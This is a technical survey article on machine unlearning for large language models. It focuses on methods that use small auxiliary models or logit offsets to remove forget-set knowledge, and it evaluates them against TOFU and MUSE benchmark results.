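# Using smaller models to guide knowledge removal from larger language models

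## What unlearning asks of a language model, and where a small model comes in

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some part of its training data. Large language models learn to predict how a passage continues by training on huge collections of text, and people want some of that text unlearned for several reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their personal data. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Deleting the files would not meet these demands, because training has already encoded their content in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

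The only certain way to remove the knowledge is to delete the files and retrain the model from scratch. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, at more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The paper's approximate method took about one hour. Most unlearning research looks for such shortcuts, and one family of them uses a second, much smaller model to make the correction.

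### The task

The forget set is the part of the target model P's training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. The retrained model, Q, is the target model as it would be if trained on everything except the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding, among all the output distributions U that a method can produce, the one with the smallest distance D(U, Q) from the retrained model's.

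Under this definition, a model can also forget too much. A model that never read a book can still guess some answers about it correctly, so a model that fails every question on the forget set is further from Q than one that answers correctly as often as Q does. Suppressing the unwanted data below that level is over-unlearning. It can also reveal the deletion, since an observer who sees that a model is abnormally ignorant of one person's records can infer that they were once in its training data.

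Q is not available for a commercial model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outside auditors cannot see the training data. In experiments, researchers therefore tend to take a finished model, train it briefly on new material (fine-tuning), and then try to remove part of that material. Q then takes little compute to produce, because it is the same starting model fine-tuned without the forget set. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish this set-up from removing knowledge that a model picked up during its original training, often from many scattered documents. Success at removing fine-tuned material, which is easier, does not guarantee success at removing knowledge from the original training.

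### How a language model chooses a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the fraction. Adding a number c to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against the others by exp(c), so lowering a logit by 2.3 divides those odds by about ten. Anyone who can add numbers to the logits can therefore change what the model writes without changing its weights.

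### Benchmarks and their measures

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, based on assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. Because the authors do not exist, no model has read about them before, and the experimenters control exactly what a model is taught about them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Three other sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, test for damage to knowledge progressively further from the forget set.

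TOFU scores answers in several ways. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer. A second score is the probability the model gives to the reference answer, adjusted for length. The truth ratio divides the average probability of five false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer. If the model still gives far more probability to an invented novelist's true genre, "historical fiction", than to "romance", the ratio is low, even if the model no longer recites the original sentence.

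Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's across all questions in the forget set. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For Llama 2 7B before any unlearning, with 20 authors to forget, forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily distinguished it from the retrained model. A value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference, though one may still exist. With two authors to forget, the test has only 40 questions, which makes a difference easier to miss.

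Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores (probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio on each of the three sets outside the forget set), so a single bad score lowers it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

Invented biographies are short and tidy. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text instead, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Verbatim memorization is the overlap between the true continuation of a passage and what the model writes when given the passage's opening. Knowledge memorization is the overlap between correct answers and the model's answers to questions about the text. The same question-and-answer score on the retain set measures utility. Privacy leakage asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set had been in the training data. A membership inference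 attack tries to separate the forget set from similar text that the model never saw, using the probabilities the model assigns, and an area-under-the-curve score (AUC) sums up how well it does. An AUC of 0.5 amounts to guessing, while 0 or 1 means perfect separation. The benchmark reports

privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of Q) / AUC of Q

so that zero is ideal, a large negative number indicates that traces remain, and a large positive number indicates over-unlearning.

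*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought these and other tests into one software package and combined ten measures on TOFU into a single number. This number is the harmonic mean of a memorization score (reversed, so that higher means less knowledge), a privacy score and a utility score. The retrained model gets only 0.58, because its memorization score is 0.31 while the other two are close to 1. The target is therefore 0.58, since a method could score far above that only by showing less knowledge than a model that never saw the data.

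They also tested the measures on 30 models that had learned the forget set in varied forms and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.95. ROUGE is easy to interpret but separated them less well, with an AUC of 0.79. In their version of the truth ratio, unlike TOFU's, higher values mean more knowledge.

### Changing the large model's own weights

The obvious way to unlearn is direct fine-tuning, which means training P further with an objective meant to remove what it learned from the forget set. L(F) is the usual training loss on the forget set, which is high when the model gives the text low probability, and L(R) is the loss on the retain set.

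- Gradient ascent raises L(F) and does nothing else. It is ordinary training in reverse.
- Gradient difference minimizes −L(F) + L(R), so that each step away from the forget set comes with ordinary practice on the retain set.
- KL minimization also raises L(F), but adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities on the retain set. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, supplies the penalty.
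- Data relabeling pairs the forget-set questions with new answers such as "I do not know the answer" and trains on those.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. NPO fixes this by using the loss (2/β) log(1 + r^β) for each forget-set answer, where β is a positive constant and r is the probability the model now gives the answer divided by the probability the original model gave it. As r falls towards zero, the loss flattens out at zero and stops pushing the probability down. Li and colleagues report that NPO's inventors proved that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and that it becomes gradient ascent as β goes to zero.

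Reversed training also fails to target the knowledge to be removed. Most tokens in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a line in which Harry Potter introduces himself. Training the model not to predict "Harry" after "my name is" damages its understanding of that phrase, not its knowledge of the books. When a token does depend on the books, as with the names of Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" mostly shifts that probability to "Hermione".

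Unlearning repeatedly fails in two ways. One is that the model starts producing gibberish. Maini and colleagues saw models lose the ability to write sentences after two passes over the forget set, even with methods that also trained on the retain set. Asked about an invented author's future, one model produced "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." The other is that the model loses knowledge nobody asked to remove. When they used gradient difference to make a model forget ten invented authors, its scores fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors, and very little on general facts, so the damage was greater for knowledge more similar to the forget set.

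Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much unlearning damaged other knowledge at a fixed level of forgetting. They tuned each method until its ROUGE on the forget set matched the retrained model's, about 39 out of 100. At that level, gradient ascent had cut ROUGE from 96 to 51 on the remaining invented authors and from 85 to 52 on real authors. Relabeling kept ROUGE on the remaining invented authors at 85, but it taught the model to decline the questions while removing very little of the knowledge. The model still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability score of 92.5, compared with 98.3 before unlearning and 15.2 for the retrained model.

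Results on the news articles in MUSE show how hard it is to reach Q. In the table, the added loss and penalty apply to the retain set. All scores are out of 100 except privacy leakage, which is a percentage.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
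| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent and NPO both make the model useless unless the retain set is protected. With the KL penalty, much of the knowledge remains and the membership attack succeeds almost as well as it did before unlearning.

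Later variants do better. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, gradient difference scored 0.009, NPO 0.15 and SimNPO 0.53. SimNPO drops NPO's reference to the original model and adjusts for answer length, and it kept the model's utility intact. The ranking is uncertain because it changes under a different scoring rule. Still, beating only gradient ascent is weak evidence that a small-model method works well.

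### Why use a small model

An auxiliary model is a smaller model whose outputs correct the target model's. Lower-case letters denote auxiliary models, with p for one that has learned the unwanted data and q for one that has not.

The most obvious reason to use a small model is that training it takes less computation, because fewer weights are updated. Huang and colleagues note that the large model's logits on the training examples can be computed in one pass beforehand, because the large model never changes. These savings apply only to training. When the correction is computed token by token, the small models have to run alongside the large one whenever it is used, and Li and colleagues rate such methods low on efficiency because of the added complexity.

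Another reason to use a small model is that the person who wants the removal may not have access to the large model's weights. Methods require one of three levels of access. With the weights, a user can use any method, including direct fine-tuning. With the logits, a user can read the scores for the next token and alter them before a token is chosen, but cannot change the model. With text only, a user can rewrite the prompt, send the question elsewhere or filter the reply. Huang and colleagues call their target a "black box", which many people would take to mean text-only access, but their method reads the target's logits at every step and would not work through an interface that returns only text.

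Under European rules, a developer cannot always process deletion requests together. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask 31 days apart, when each request is due within 30 days. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and the protected variants to four batches of news in turn, and utility tended to fall with each round. A developer could instead make a small model for each request or customer and attach it to the same unchanged base model. This avoids repeatedly changing the large model's weights and storing a separate copy of it for each version.

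The drawback of correcting the logits is that the base model keeps what it learned. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended to suppress it, and they class logit corrections as suppression. Suppression may be enough for a service that filters dangerous answers, but it may not satisfy a law that requires erasure. They also review findings that many removal methods work by suppressing knowledge too, so the distinction is less sharp in practice.

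### From products of experts to "Who's Harry Potter?"

Huang and colleagues trace the idea of correcting one model with others to the product of experts, which Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that several models assign to each outcome, then rescales the results into a single distribution. Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so multiplying the probabilities corresponds to adding these scores. DExperts (2021) and contrastive decoding (2023) contrast the scores of different models during text generation to control or improve the output.

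Eldan and Russinovich brought the subtraction to unlearning. Nobody knows how to train a model backwards cleanly, they reasoned, but training it further on the unwanted text is easy. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter books and related material, about 3 million tokens in all. This "reinforced" copy leans towards Harry Potter even where the prompt hardly calls for it. Tokens whose logits rose in the copy are the suspicious ones, and lowering them should leave what a reader ignorant of the books would say:

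generic logits = original logits − α · max(0, reinforced logits − original logits)

They set α, the strength of the correction, to 5. They then fine-tuned the original model, using the result as training labels.

Subtraction alone worked poorly. The score for familiarity with the books never fell by more than a factor of 0.3, and the model still named Harry's best friends. The paper suggests two causes. A token that is already almost certain has little room to rise, so the further training leaves no difference to subtract. And if the further training only swaps the order of "Ron" and "Hermione" in the model's predictions, the formula lowers the probability of one name and raises that of the other. The researchers therefore added a different source of labels. GPT-4 listed some 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, a program replaced them with ordinary ones, and the original model's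 predictions on the altered text became the basis for the subtraction. With both parts, familiarity dropped from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, went from 0.577 to 0.557. A few leaks remained, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools.

Lee and colleagues later tested a simpler version of the subtraction, which left out the name replacement and adjusted the model's probabilities as it generated text. On the Harry Potter books, it cut the verbatim memorization score from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. But the model could still answer questions about the books. Its knowledge memorization score fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9.

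In both experiments the helper was as large as the model it corrected. Task vectors, a related technique, require this because they subtract the weights of a further-trained copy from the original's, so each weight in one model needs a counterpart in the other. Logits can be combined across models of different sizes, since two models with the same vocabulary produce the same number of scores. The arithmetic in Eldan and Russinovich's method therefore does not require the further-trained model to have 7 billion weights.

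## How a small model's change is carried over to a large one

A pair of small models can replace the full-size copy in Eldan and Russinovich's subtraction. One of the pair, p, has learned the unwanted data and the other, q, has not. At each step the software gives p, q and the target model P the same text, collects their logits for the next token and combines them:

corrected logits = logits of P + α · (logits of q − logits of p)

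The bracketed term is the logit offset, and the operator sets the correction strength α. Huang and colleagues applied this formula to unlearning in 2024. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) also uses it, and the letters P, Q, p and q come from that paper.

### The same formula in probabilities

Since logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, replacing them with log-probabilities changes the formula only by a constant:

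log(corrected probability) = log P + α · (log q − log p) + constant

P, q and p now stand for the probabilities that the three models give to one token. Taking exponentials turns the sums into products:

corrected probability ∝ P · (q / p)^α

The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means the software still has to divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The formula is a product of experts in which P supplies the general ability and the ratio q/p supplies the correction.

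If q and p give a token about the same probability, the ratio is close to 1 and P's probability for that token changes little. Huang and colleagues expect this for questions unrelated to the forget set. If q gives the token a much lower probability than p does, the token becomes less likely, which is the intended effect on an unwanted answer. If q gives it a much higher probability, the token becomes more likely. Unlearning also requires these increases, because a model not trained on text about an author would spread probability over other plausible answers.

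### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone asks which genre an author in the forget set writes in. For simplicity, only three genres are possible, and each is one token. The correct answer is historical fiction.

| | Historical fiction | Romance | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (large model) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| p (small, knows the author) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| q (small, does not) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
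| q / p | 0.33 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| P · (q / p) | 0.267 | 0.270 | 0.117 |
| Corrected, α = 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Corrected, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

At α = 1, the probability of the true answer, historical fiction, falls from 0.80 to 0.41, the same as romance. At α = 2, it falls to 0.10. Whether 0.10 is too low depends on the retrained model Q. If Q would give historical fiction a probability of 0.25, α = 1 leaves some of the knowledge in place and α = 2 over-unlearns.

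The formula can remove a fact only if p and q differ. Suppose the small model never learned the fact in training. Then p gives the same 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35 as q, all three ratios are 1, and P keeps its 0.80. Raising α does not help, since 1 to any power is 1.

### When the correction is exact

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, begin their explanation of the method with a sanity check. If p were P itself and q were Q, then at α = 1 the corrected log-probability would be log P − (log P − log Q), which is log Q. This has no practical use, because anyone who had Q would simply run it. Their Proposition 1 then loosens the requirement. Suppose that for a given prompt there is a number m such that, for every token,

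log p − log q = m · (log P − log Q)

Setting α = 1/m then recovers Q exactly. The proof takes two lines:

log P − (1/m) · (log p − log q) = log P − (1/m) · m · (log P − log Q)

= log P − log P + log Q = log Q

The number m is the size of the change in the small pair divided by the size of the change that retraining would make in the large model. If the change in the small pair is half as large, m is 0.5 and α should be 2. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The changes in the odds between tokens only need to be proportional, because an extra constant that is equal for all tokens would cancel when the software renormalizes.

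The proof is valid, so the result depends on whether its assumption holds. The assumption requires the same m for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the worked example fails to meet it even with three. If Q gives 0.25 to historical fiction, 0.45 to romance and 0.30 to mystery, α has to be about 1.34 to match the odds of historical fiction against romance, but about 1.52 to match its odds against mystery. No single value of α reproduces Q, although the small pair moves every genre in the correct direction.

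The proposition also does not establish that m is the same for every prompt. It shows that α need not depend on the token, but α may still differ between prompts, and the methods use one fixed α for all of them. Suppose m is 1 for questions about birthplaces and 0.5 for questions about genres. Setting α to 1 then removes all the excess knowledge of birthplaces but only half of the excess on genres, measured in logarithms. If P's odds on the true genre were 16 times too high, they would still be 4 times too high after the correction. Merchant and Levy's results suggest that m varies, at least between settings, since the best α was 1.5 on TOFU with one small pair and 0.8 on MUSE's news questions with another.

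A small m also amplifies accidental differences between p and q. If the small pair shows only a tenth of the change, α has to be 10, which raises the ratio q/p to the tenth power, including where the two models differ by accident. If q happens to give a token 10 percent more probability than p does, that token becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to a token on which they agree.

Suriyakumar and colleagues accept that strict proportionality is probably too much to ask, and they offer a relaxed version. For tokens that P rates at least as high as Q does, suppose that the ratio

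(log p − log q) / (log P − log Q)

always lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. They then recommend an α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁, which should bring the result approximately into line with Q. They give no bound on the remaining error, and it can be large. If c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 2, any α from 0.5 to 2 is allowed, and the correction to a token can be anywhere from a quarter of the right size to four times the right size. Where the right correction is to divide a token's probability by 10, the formula might divide it by 1.8 or by 10,000 before renormalizing.

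The relaxed condition also leaves out tokens that should become more likely. In the worked example, it applies only to historical fiction, the one genre to which P gives a higher probability than Q does. The ratio for that genre is 0.94, so the recommended α is 1.06. The corrected probability of historical fiction is then 0.38, well above Q's 0.25, because the probabilities of romance and mystery did not rise enough. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous guarantees beyond the "simplistic setting of Proposition 1", so experiments are needed to determine whether the correction comes close enough to Q.

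### What earlier work carried from small models to large ones

Researchers used the formula to avoid fine-tuning large models before it was used for unlearning. In that work, q is a fine-tuned small model and p is the same model before fine-tuning.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, started from the identity that a fine-tuned model's probability for any answer equals the original model's probability multiplied by the ratio between the two. They called the logarithm of this ratio the "behavior delta" and asked what happens when the ratio comes from models of a different size. For instance, to imitate a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, they took the original 70B model's log-probabilities and added the difference between those of the 7B chat model and the original 7B model.

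The researchers tested this on three families of models, with GPT-4 grading the answers for helpfulness and factual accuracy. Replacing a small chat model with a large one makes answers more accurate, and combining a large original model with a small pair achieved nearly 70 percent of that gain. Using a larger original model mostly improved accuracy, while taking the fine-tuning from a larger pair mostly improved helpfulness. For example, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the small original model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities. The small chat model has learned to answer with a place, but not which place is correct. The ratio between the two small models' probabilities rules out the year, and the large model supplies the correct city.

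Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula with α = 1 and tested it on standard benchmarks. Their headline result is that a 7B pair closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's own chat version. That figure is an average over five quite different measures:

| Measure | 70B untuned | 70B with small pair | 70B tuned directly |
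|---|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (accuracy) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, informative and true | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The small pair closed the whole gap on toxicity and more than the whole gap on the open-ended misleading questions, but only about half of it on arithmetic. Programming transferred less well. With a 7B code specialist as q, the corrected 13B model solved 65.7 percent of one set of problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9 percent for the small specialist alone and 78.6 percent for a directly trained 13B specialist.

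A later method, *RAST* (2025), transfers reasoning in a similar way. It computes the offset by comparing a small model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. The offset raises the scores of words that mark a turn in an argument, such as "instead", but not of words like "of".

These results show that an offset from a small pair can drastically change a large model's output without making it incoherent. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that end with four hash symbols followed by the answer. When they applied the offset to large models that had not learned this format, more than 99 percent of the solutions followed it. An offset can thus make a very unlikely token the most likely one, and lowering the probability of a likely token uses the same arithmetic.

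These results are weaker evidence that the removal of a fact will transfer. A habit such as declining to answer affects the same few words in thousands of contexts, so a small model has many chances to learn and apply it. Removing a person's birthplace means changing a particular name after a particular question, and after every other prompt that could elicit that name. Liu and colleagues' analysis points to this difference. In arithmetic solutions, the offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. On misleading questions, the words it promoted most included "While", "common" (as in "a common myth") and "provide" (as in "I cannot provide").

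Their closest test of factual transfer used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They continued training a 7B model on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about more recent events, which raised its accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. Adding the offset to GPT-3.5's scores raised that model's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. This gain is statistically significant but about a quarter of the small model's. The experiment also added facts rather than removing them, and adding a fact does not require finding every paraphrase of it.

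There is a further reason not to lean on this work. Liu and colleagues point out that at α = 1 the terms can be regrouped:

corrected logits = logits of q + (logits of P − logits of p)

Read this way, the formula starts from the small model q and adds whatever the large model P has learned beyond p. This is the main attraction for fine-tuning, since the large model's knowledge survives and the question about Yo-Yo Ma is answered correctly. The accuracy gains that Mitchell and colleagues report depend on the correction leaving the large model's facts intact. In unlearning, however, the bracketed term also contains everything P knows about the forget set that p failed to learn, and the formula adds this knowledge to the output of q, which was free of it.

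### What the large model knows and the small one does not

How much of the change carries over depends on how closely p's knowledge of the forget set matches P's. Research on memorization suggests that ordinarily trained models of very different sizes do not match well. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) counted a passage as memorized if a model reproduced all 32 tokens of its continuation. A model with 12 billion weights had memorized 95.6 percent of the passages that a model with 70 million weights had, but these made up only 19.7 percent of what the larger model had memorized. A correction that relied on the small model's memory would have missed the rest.

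A small model that has not memorized a passage can still continue it with text that resembles the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared continuations of passages that only a 6-billion-weight model had memorized. The smaller models stayed on topic and wrote grammatical sentences but got the content wrong. If p behaves this way on a passage in the forget set, then p and q may both produce plausible text in the right style, and the ratio between them will be near 1 at the words that carry the information.

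These studies probably overstate the problem for unlearning. A model of that kind sees most passages only a few times in its original training, whereas someone building p can train it on the forget set repeatedly until it memorizes the text. Repetition is less likely to help with knowledge that P can reach indirectly. Suppose the forget set includes the city where an author was born, and someone asks which country's passport she would have held at birth. P may combine the birthplace with historical facts to answer, while p gives the birthplace when asked directly but fails at the extra step. The outputs of p and q then match on the passport question, so P's answer does not change. The same could happen with an unusual paraphrase, or with a question in a language that the small model handles badly.

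Merchant and Levy found consistent results in an extreme case, where they replaced the small neural networks with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and cannot reason. The trigram models worked surprisingly well on some MUSE tests, largely because the questions resembled the training text, but failed almost completely on TOFU's more complex questions.

The most direct evidence for transfer comes from a study of training data in general. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes, from 40 to 760 million weights, on each of ten training sets. They found that training sets that raised or lowered a small model's loss on a test generally did the same to the largest model's loss. The correlation was high even for a 57-million-weight model trained with 175 times less computation than the largest. On two tests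 it was high even though the small models answered no better than chance, so a small model's loss can reflect the effect of data on a task the model cannot perform.

A high correlation resembles the assumption in Proposition 1. It means that the change in the large model's loss is roughly linearly related to the change in the small model's, with a slope that corresponds to m. But the slope can differ between tests, and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct text, while the correction needs the right ratio for every token that might replace it. The training sets also differed on a large scale, whereas unlearning usually concerns a small part of the data.

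For the smallest models, with 40 million weights, the correlation weakened on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, both of which ask for specific answers to factual questions. On individual questions, the 57-million-weight model tracked the large one closely on most of the common-sense test HellaSwag and less well on SQuAD. These exceptions are worrying for unlearning because a forget set of personal details looks more like SQuAD than HellaSwag. The largest model in the study was also smaller than many of the auxiliary models that unlearning researchers use, so the results may not carry over to models of that size.

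### When the small pair differs for other reasons

The formula treats any disagreement between p and q as an effect of the forget set, but random noise can also make them disagree, especially on very unlikely tokens. If p gives a token one chance in a hundred million and q gives it one in a million, neither number means much, but their ratio is 100, enough to lift a token to which P gave 0.001 to about 0.1 before renormalizing. Mitchell and colleagues, concerned about the same problem in the ratio between a large and a small original model, tried setting the ratio to 1 for all tokens except the most likely ones that together held 95 percent of the small chat model's probability. Factual errors per answer went from 0.300 to 0.289, and a stricter cut-off of 90 percent raised them to 0.352, so extreme ratios seem to have done little harm in that experiment.

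Training p and q on different material is a more systematic source of error. Merchant and Levy discuss this for TOFU, where the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set. If p learned only from the forget set and q only from the retain set, q would have had far more training, which would account for much of the offset. So they trained p on both sets and q on the retain set alone, leaving the forget set as the main difference. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem at the outset by starting both models from the same checkpoint, so the offset is zero until training changes one of them.

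Suriyakumar and colleagues trained p on the forget set alone and q on the retain set alone, which can alter knowledge that should stay as it is. In an invented example, the correct genre of an author in the retain set gets a probability of 0.80 from P, 0.60 from q, which was trained on text about her, and 0.20 from p, which was not. At α = 1 the correct answer rises to 0.96, although removing the forget set should barely have affected it. On TOFU, their corrected models scored higher on utility than the retrained model, although on MUSE's news articles the corrected model scored slightly lower. They credit the gain on TOFU to the better text that contrasting two models is known to produce, but q's extra training on the retained authors could also account for part of it. Under either explanation, the correction on TOFU did more than remove the forget set, because a method that reproduced Q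 exactly would have had the same utility as Q.

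## Training one small model to supply the correction

The offset formula uses two small models, but two methods published in 2024 train only one. In offset unlearning, Huang and colleagues train a small model to steer the large one away from the forget set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), which trains a small model to remember the forget set and then subtracts its logits from the target model's. Both groups ran their main experiments on models from 2023 (Llama 2 and, for one of the ULD tests, Mistral 7B), so the numbers may not carry over to current models.

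### How offset unlearning trains its small model

Offset unlearning starts with two identical copies of a small chat model. One copy, p, stays frozen, and so does the target model P. Only the other copy, q, changes. Each training step has four parts:

1. The software gives all three models a question from the forget set together with its answer.
2. It combines their logits with the offset formula, using α = 1.
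3. It computes an unlearning loss, such as the one for gradient ascent, on the combined probabilities.
4. It adjusts q's weights to reduce that loss.

Before the first training step, the combined system answers exactly as P does. Huang and colleagues adjusted the weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each. This lets the training fit on a single graphics processor.

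Because the loss depends on the combined output, the method can work even if the small model never learned the unwanted fact. In the earlier example about an author's genre, a p that had not learned about the author gave 0.20 to historical fiction, 0.45 to romance and 0.35 to mystery, and a q that had not learned about the author either could not correct P. Training on the combined output would keep changing q, because P's 0.80 for historical fiction still raises that genre's combined probability. To bring the combination to the retrained model's 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, q has to reach about 0.02, 0.38 and 0.60. By itself, this q over-unlearns, since it gives the true genre a far lower probability than a model that had never learned about the author would, but the extra reduction cancels P's knowledge when the models are combined.

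This helps only as far as q's changes generalize beyond the forget set. q may still behave like p on the earlier passport question, which is not in that set. A q trained this way also suits only one target model at one correction strength, because the shift it learns depends on how much knowledge that model contains.

Offset unlearning has the same faults as the loss it uses. With gradient ascent, training minimizes the logarithm of c, the combined system's probability for the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to q's logit for that token is α(1 − c), so it gets steeper as the system forgets. With α = 1, the slope is 0.02 when c is 0.98 and 0.9 when c is 0.1.

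### What offset unlearning kept and lost

Huang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with 10 authors to forget. The target was the 13B chat version of Llama 2, and the small model was the 7B version. They adjusted the learning rates so that every method's ROUGE on the forget set matched the retrained model's, as described earlier.

| Objective | Method | Remaining invented authors (ROUGE) | Real authors (ROUGE) | World facts (ROUGE) | Model utility | Forget quality |
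|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before unlearning | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 62.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| None | Retrained model | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Direct | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 32.7 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gradient ascent | Offset | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 48.6 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient difference | Direct | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 | 51.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient difference | Offset | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 | 50.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
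| KL minimization | Direct | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 33.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL minimization | Offset | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 50.4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Data relabeling | Direct | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 56.1 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Data relabeling | Offset | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 58.6 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

With gradient ascent, offset unlearning scored 23 points higher than direct fine-tuning on real authors and 2 points higher on world facts, but 10 points lower on the remaining invented authors. The pattern was the same with KL minimization. Huang and colleagues say that their method does better on real authors in general, but the ROUGE scores support this for only two of the four objectives. Offset unlearning scored lower on the remaining invented authors with all four.

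Which of these measures matters more depends on the purpose. A company that deletes one customer's records from a model trained on thousands of similar records should look at performance on the remaining invented authors, since they are most similar to the forget set. On that measure, offset unlearning did worse than direct fine-tuning, and both scored far below the retrained model.

Offset unlearning's gains in model utility seem to overstate how much damage it avoids. With gradient ascent, direct fine-tuning cut the probability score on the remaining invented authors from 97.9 to 8.0, while offset unlearning cut it to 26.1. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so the 8.0 pulls it down sharply. Changing only that score to 26.1 would raise direct fine-tuning's utility from 33 to 48, closing almost all of the gap between the methods.

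With gradient ascent, offset unlearning gave the correct answers in the forget set an average probability score of 15.2, the same as the retrained model's, while direct fine-tuning pushed the score down to 3.4. Every unlearned model could still be easily distinguished from the retrained one by the statistical test, as the best forget quality in the table is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The two methods also lost knowledge in a different order. As gradient ascent progressed, offset unlearning at first lost knowledge of the forget set and the remaining invented authors faster than direct fine-tuning did. Direct fine-tuning later lost knowledge of real authors that offset unlearning mostly kept. Huang and colleagues attribute this to changed training dynamics but don't test an explanation. Perhaps q learned a rule for questions that look like TOFU's, which would affect all the invented authors and spare the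 real ones.

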